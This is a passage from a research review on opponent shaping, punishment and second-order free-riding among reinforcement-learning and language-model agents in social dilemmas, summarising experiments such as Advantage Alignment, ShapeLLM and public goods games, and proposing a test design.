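Advantage Alignment is one of the few shaping methods that researchers have tested in larger groups. An agent's advantage, A, is how much better an action turns out than the agent's average expectation. For agent i at time t, the method replaces the usual advantage with

A_i(t) + βγ × (sum of i's past advantages) × (sum of the other agents' advantages at t)

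where β sets the weight of shaping and γ is the discount factor. The past advantages are also discounted.

With two players, this is close to tit-for-tat, since an agent that has done well is more likely to help its partner. In a larger group, the formula sums over all the other agents without distinguishing which of them helped or hurt the shaper, so the response to one greedy agent can fall on everybody else. The same problem arises when a shaper in the public goods game withholds its contribution from the whole group.

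In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested the method in Commons Harvest, a seven-player game with six bushes whose apples grow back as they do in Harvest. Five copies of the trained agent played with two greedy exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an exploiter baseline scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63, while no rival method averaged more than 0.94. The copied agent was the best of ten trained, so a typical one may do worse.

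The weight β made a large difference to what the agents learned:

| β | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Agents eat apples as fast as they can |
| 1 | Agents guard their own bushes, firing at anyone who comes near, and pick with some restraint |
| 2 | Agents move around on fixed paths and leave enough apples on each bush |

The agents trained with β = 2 earned the most together, but greedy agents could exploit them, and they did poorly in the evaluation. The agents that guarded their bushes scored best. An agent that drives others away keeps most of the apples it saves, so it has little reason to leave enforcement to another agent. These agents avoided second-order free-riding by turning a shared resource into private ones, which wouldn't work for the clean water in Cleanup.

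The set-up also makes free-riding among the five copies less likely. During training, they all used the current version of one policy, alongside two older versions. A change that made one copy leave enforcement to the others would have made the other four do the same in similar situations. Separately trained agents could more easily learn to leave enforcement to others.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy, by default with five companies and three investors. Companies can spend capital on reducing climate risk, which benefits all of them. The study compares how this spending affects the company's own capital and everyone's capital. There is a dilemma when the company loses but the companies as a group gain. The same dilemma arises in the payoff models when shaping costs more than one agent's share of the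 benefit but less than the group's total benefit.

In the original simulation, spending reduced climate risk so little that there was hardly any dilemma, and the researchers had to make spending 70 times as effective. Agents using Advantage Alignment then achieved the highest total wealth while spending significantly less on reducing risk than the other agents. However, the study mainly measures total wealth, total spending and the final level of risk. Like LIO's group totals, these measures don't show which agents paid.

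### An experiment that could settle the question

A better test could use Cleanup with three naive learners and two other agents, A and B. Only A would be able to shape in half the runs, and both A and B would in the rest. The game and group size would stay the same, so if A shaped less when B could shape too, B's ability to shape would be the likely reason. The researchers would also need to compare how long the group took to start cooperating and how often it failed, because A might shape less only because B was doing an efficient share of the work.

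At the start of each trial, each agent able to shape would choose whether to shape or to behave as a naive learner. It would learn only from its own reward. A and B would come from separate populations, and the researchers would reshuffle partners after every trial so that no pair could evolve as a unit.

Shaping effort needs its own measure. For an agent that shapes through its play, this could be the gap between what it earned in an episode and the most it could have earned in that episode against the same co-players. Cleaning that already served its immediate interest would then not count as effort. The replay test that Lee and colleagues used could show which agent was shaping the others. If the naive learners cooperated much less when the researchers replayed a trial with agent A using its final behaviour throughout, the changes in A's behaviour must have mattered.

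Another option is to give agents a separate action for enforcement. The version of Cleanup in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* lets an agent give up 1 unit of reward to take 50 from another, so researchers can count enforcement separately from cleaning. But an enforcer gives up so little that it would have little reason to wait for someone else to enforce. Researchers would have to vary the amount an enforcer gives up between runs, from a small part of what it gains to more than all of it.

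The researchers could then compare the payoffs from shaping and waiting. Hughes and colleagues did something similar for cleaning, as *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* recounts. They took away some agents' ability to clean, gave the others a small group reward, and compared what cleaners and non-cleaners earned in groups of different composition. Doing the same with the ability to shape would show which kind of game the shapers are in:

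| Better choice if nobody else shapes | Better choice if another agent shapes | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Wait | A volunteer's dilemma |
| Wait | Wait | No shaping unless the agents can enforce an agreement to share it |
| Shape | Shape | More shaping than the group needs |
| Wait | Shape | Joint shaping, if enough agents start together |

Five runs would be too few. With the earlier values of 12 for the gain and 3 for the effort, two potential shapers that each randomise would both fail to act 6.25% of the time. Five runs would include no such failure 72% of the time, and it would take 47 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

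## Experiments with language-model agents

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also play these games by reading the rules and the history of play as text and replying with a move. Unlike the simulated learners discussed so far, they start with habits learned from human writing, which may include fairness and punishment. Experiments with these agents examine whether they can shape other agents and, separately, whether they will give up reward to enforce cooperation.

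The answers depend partly on whether the agents learn. A developer can keep training a model while it plays, which changes its parameters. Otherwise the model can adapt only in context, by reading what has happened so far and changing its replies, as the mutual extortioners of Weis and colleagues did within an episode. An agent that does neither can't be shaped.

### Training one language model to shape another

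In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, both players keep training. The method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. Each player is a copy of a small model, gemma-2-2b-it, and answers with a single letter, such as C or D. Each trial has five episodes of 20 rounds. As in SHAPER, the shaper updates once per trial, while its partner, a naive learner, updates after every episode. The naive learner sees only the last round. The shaper also sees a running count of how often each pair of moves has occurred during the trial, so it can detect changes in its partner.

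These are the average rewards per round after training:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets nothing. An extortioner that left its partner no worse off than under mutual defection could earn at most 3.67. The shaper earned more because its partner kept cooperating even though it earned almost nothing. The partner may have explored too little to find a better option, like the under-rewarded lever-puller in the Escape Room.

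The 3.96 figure doesn't include what the shaper gave up earlier. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep its partner cooperating, and only later reduced it towards zero. Partners that started out less cooperative needed a longer stretch of cooperation before the shaper could exploit them. Shaping effort therefore depended on the partner, though the shaper benefited in every case. Extra information alone didn't produce the effect. When the researchers gave a naive learner a similar count that restarted every episode, both players still ended up defecting.

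The Stag Hunt result would matter more in a group. Two naive learners usually settled for hunting hare, which is safe but worth less, whereas a shaper got both players to hunt stag. Both gained 2.66 per round, so if shaping used up part of that gain, two agents able to shape would face a volunteer's dilemma, in which each would prefer that the other do it. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, as in the Coin Game, the partner had nothing to gain by waiting for the other player to do the shaping.

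To get cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers had to raise the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, leaving its partner's unchanged. Under the original payoffs, the shaper would have earned about 3 by cooperating, roughly 1 less than it got by exploiting its partner. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. Cooperating then becomes the shaper's best move in any single round, whatever the partner does, and the partner's best reply is to defect. An agent that cares about the group can therefore end up cooperating while its partner exploits it.

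All of these games have two players, so they show that a language model can learn to shape but don't show who would do the shaping in a group.

### Who pays when nobody has to

Only experiments in which agents choose whether to punish can answer the second question. If researchers instruct a model to always punish defectors and it does, the experiment shows that the model follows instructions, not whether it would give up some of its own payoff to punish by choice.

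In *Outraged AI* (2025), a language model watches two simulated players divide money over 60 trials and decides each time whether to punish. The split doesn't affect the model, so it has no stake in changing anyone's behaviour. The paper argues that language models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness. But the model is the only possible punisher, so it can't leave the punishing to someone else.

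*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer with a group experiment in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent first joined a group with sanctions or one without. It then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members shared it equally. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 further tokens on each other and keep the rest. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment. The prompts didn't tell the agents what to aim for.

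If all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, an agent that contributes nothing gains 15.4 tokens. Six punishment tokens are enough to cancel that gain. If a single fine were enough to make the free-rider contribute fully from then on, every other member would gain 4.6 tokens a round, and a lone punisher would recover its 6 tokens within two rounds. The agents would then face a volunteer's dilemma.

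The last column of the table is an estimate based on the models' contributions and payoffs. Rewards only move tokens between agents, while each punishment token reduces the total by 4, so the shortfall in the average payoff shows how much the agents punished. The estimate assumes that agents outside the sanctioning group also kept a second allowance of 20, as the paper's sample histories indicate.

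| Model | Average contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Average payoff | Punishment tokens per member per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 48.1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 46.8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 45.7 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 41.4 | 3 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 43.7 | 1 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 48% | 43.5 | 1 |
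| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 | 1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 39.8 | 3 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 37.0 | 4 |

The last five are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that such models struggle to cooperate, and o1-mini fits this conclusion best. Its agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of cases and increasingly avoided the sanctioning group. But o3-mini at medium effort joined that group every time and had no free-riders. Its agents mostly contributed about 10 tokens, whatever the others did.

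Once in the sanctioning group, reasoning models punished at least as much as Llama and DeepSeek, so the estimates don't suggest that they refused to pay for punishment. With o3-mini at high effort, punishment used up more than the whole gain from cooperation, leaving the agents with less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed. Joining the sanctioning group doesn't show willingness to pay, because a member that punishes nobody keeps its allowance.

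The models preferred rewards to punishment, unlike the people in the 2006 experiment on which the researchers based the game. GPT-4o hardly ever punished and still had no free-riders. For Llama, the paper reports about 6 punishments for every 100 rewards. If that ratio counts tokens, each Llama agent spent more than 15 tokens a round on rewards and got about as many back. Any one of them could have kept its own tokens and still collected the others' rewards. These agents seem to have mostly avoided this form of second-order free-riding, even though it would have been very profitable.

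The agents may not have been weighing the profit at all. In single runs, Llama contributed about 94% of its tokens whether the pool's multiplier was 1.2 or 2.5, and did much the same when punishment was weak or expensive. o1-mini contributed less at the higher multiplier, although contributing cost less there. Agents that respond so little to payoffs are weak evidence about when selfish agents would leave enforcement to each other.

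The agents also explained their decisions, and a second model sorted the explanations. In the groups where cooperation collapsed, 28% of explanations for contributions mentioned free-riding, compared with about 4% of explanations for punishments and rewards. However, only agents that had joined the sanctioning group explained punishments and rewards, and an agent's stated reason may not be what drove its decision.

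These agents didn't train during the game, but they could adapt in context because each prompt included their own last five rounds and anonymous records of the others. Every agent got a new label each round, so an agent couldn't follow how a particular neighbour responded to a fine, which makes steering an individual much harder. The models date from early 2025 or before.

The missing goal also makes the agents harder to compare with selfish learners. By contrast, the prompt for a four-player game with punishment in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) states that each agent's sole objective is its own total score, so an agent that punishes does so despite an explicit reason to keep its tokens.

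### Punishment with little effect

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found almost no benefit from letting agents punish. Four copies of a Qwen 2.5 model played ten rounds with 20 tokens each, and each contributed token returned 0.4 to every player. After seeing the contributions, an agent could choose to punish another by paying 1 token to take 3 from it.

In the human study that Teo used for comparison, the chance to punish raised contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens. Here it lowered them at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Teo attributes the drop to the cost of the sanction, after trying four names for it and finding that harsher-sounding names had no consistent effect. The averages for the last round raise some doubt about that explanation:

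| Model size, in billions of parameters | No punishment | "Deduction" | "Punishment" | "Fee" | "Points" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 12.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 10.7 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

The cost is the same in all four versions, but changing the name shifted the 14-billion-parameter model's contributions by almost 5 tokens. With "fee", the 7-billion-parameter model contributed slightly more than it did without punishment. The headline figures come from the "deduction" version, so the size of the drop depends considerably on that word.

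Agents that had just received punishment were no more likely to punish in the next round (the correlation was between −0.13 and 0.12). This may reflect the experiment's design more than the models. Punishers were anonymous, and the punishment prompt printed in the paper lists the current round's contributions without mentioning any earlier punishment. An agent that saw only that prompt couldn't retaliate. If the contribution prompts also left out fines, an agent had little chance to learn that it had lost tokens for withholding contributions.

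The software also recorded zero punishment when it couldn't read an agent's reply. Teo therefore treats the punishment amounts as lower bounds, and expects little effect on the correlation. But false zeros would normally pull a correlation towards zero, so they could hide some retaliation.

The targets of punishment also varied between models. In the 1.5-billion, 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, agents that contributed more tended to receive more punishment, while the 32-billion-parameter model tended to punish low contributors. Teo calls the pattern unstable and says it needs replication.

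The "level-k" in the title refers to how many steps ahead a player reasons about others. A level-0 player doesn't think strategically, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, and so on. Teo argues that a model takes its level from the type of game and keeps it throughout. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size. The agents could see the history but made little use of it, so a shaper would have almost no way to influence them. Larger models may differ, since capable models defected in the last round of a finite game in a 2026 benchmark of 25 models that Teo cites.

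The 32-billion-parameter model did respond when Teo told it what the others would contribute. It gave between 0.47 and 0.70 more tokens for each extra token in their average contribution. Suppose four agents responded this way during play, and one of them gave 10 extra tokens each round. At the highest rate, and counting the others' responses to one another, each of the other three would add about 4.4 tokens. The leader would get back 9.25 of its 10 tokens while each follower gained 4.9, so a selfish agent would not lead alone. If two agents led by giving 10 extra tokens each, both would gain about 2.9. Leaders here would influence the others' replies rather than their learning, but the incentives are the same as in joint shaping.

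### When the prompt assigns the punisher

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested what happens when agents can also punish non-punishers. Eight Llama-3-70B agents ate out in two groups of four and split each bill equally. Ordering the cheap meal counted as cooperating and ordering the expensive one as defecting. Every agent's prompt assigned it one of four strategies:

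| Strategy | Orders | Punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator-Punisher | Cheap meal | Defectors |
| Moralist | Cheap meal | Defectors and anyone who fails to punish |
| Easy-Going Cooperator | Cheap meal | Nobody |
| Reluctant Cooperator | Expensive meal until punished, then cheap | Nobody |

After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random and might copy that agent's strategy. If the other agent had earned 2 more, the chance of switching was 88%. A formula, not the language model, determined whether the agent switched. The model only carried out the agent's current strategy, and it always chose the meal that strategy called for. The agents' strategies therefore changed during the game, but the agents did not decide to start or stop punishing.

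Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran six simulations of ten rounds each. Three began with two Reluctant Cooperators and three Moralists, and the other three began with three Reluctant Cooperators and two Moralists. When the prompts did not specify the costs, Reluctant Cooperators took over from both starting points. The researchers suggest that the model treated the unspecified fines as too small to deter them. When the researchers set the cost of punishing at 1 and the fine at 3 or 6, Reluctant Cooperators died out.

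A Reluctant Cooperator that has been punished once becomes a second-order free-rider, because it cooperates from then on but never punishes. The Moralists could fine it for not punishing, as in Axelrod's metanorm. Once only Moralists and Cooperator-Punishers were left, both earned the same, so the Moralists' extra severity no longer mattered. Moralists took over completely in one run with a fine of 3 and one with a fine of 6, and the two strategies coexisted in the other two runs. With eight agents and one run for each combination, chance could easily produce that pattern.

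The simulations thus support the older evolutionary models, in which punishment spreads if it is severe enough. But because the strategies were assigned, the simulations can't show whether a language model would choose to give up some of its own payoff to punish others.

### Norms that agents propose and learn

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), agents have more freedom. They harvest from a shared stock that grows back, without being given a formula linking their actions to their payoffs. Each agent sees what a few others did and how they fared, then decides whether to punish anyone, which lowers its own payoff. The agents also propose rules in plain language and vote on them, and the winning rule goes into everyone's next prompt.

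The researchers set the agents' starting strategies as altruistic or selfish, but the agents choose their later punishments themselves. They learn in context from their own results and those of more successful neighbours. A shaper could therefore influence what they learn, although its influence would compete with that of everything else in the prompt.

Gupta and colleagues first checked the framework with simple rule-based agents, and cooperation faded after the researchers turned punishment off partway through. The agents copied how much effort their more successful neighbours put into harvesting, what harvest those neighbours considered fair and how often they monitored others, but not how readily they punished a violation they saw. Second-order free-riding could still spread, because an agent that rarely monitors others rarely has to give up some of its own payoff to punish them.

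Gupta and colleagues report that punishment and social learning can produce cooperation in different language models, which differ systematically in how well they sustain it. They mainly measure how long the group lasts and how close its harvest comes to the sustainable maximum. Like LIO's group totals, these measures don't show who did the punishing. Voting for a rule doesn't lower an agent's payoff but enforcing it does, so an agent could vote for strict enforcement and leave the work to others.

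*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (August 2026) adds formal authority to the public goods game, using groups of language models with managers and elections. The experimenter can vary how transparent punishment is, which matters for second-order free-riding here, as it does for metanorms. Elections could give a manager a reason to punish that ordinary members lack, much as follower support did for the leaders Ozono and colleagues studied. But if punishing is part of the manager's role, the experimenter has decided in advance who bears the burden of it.
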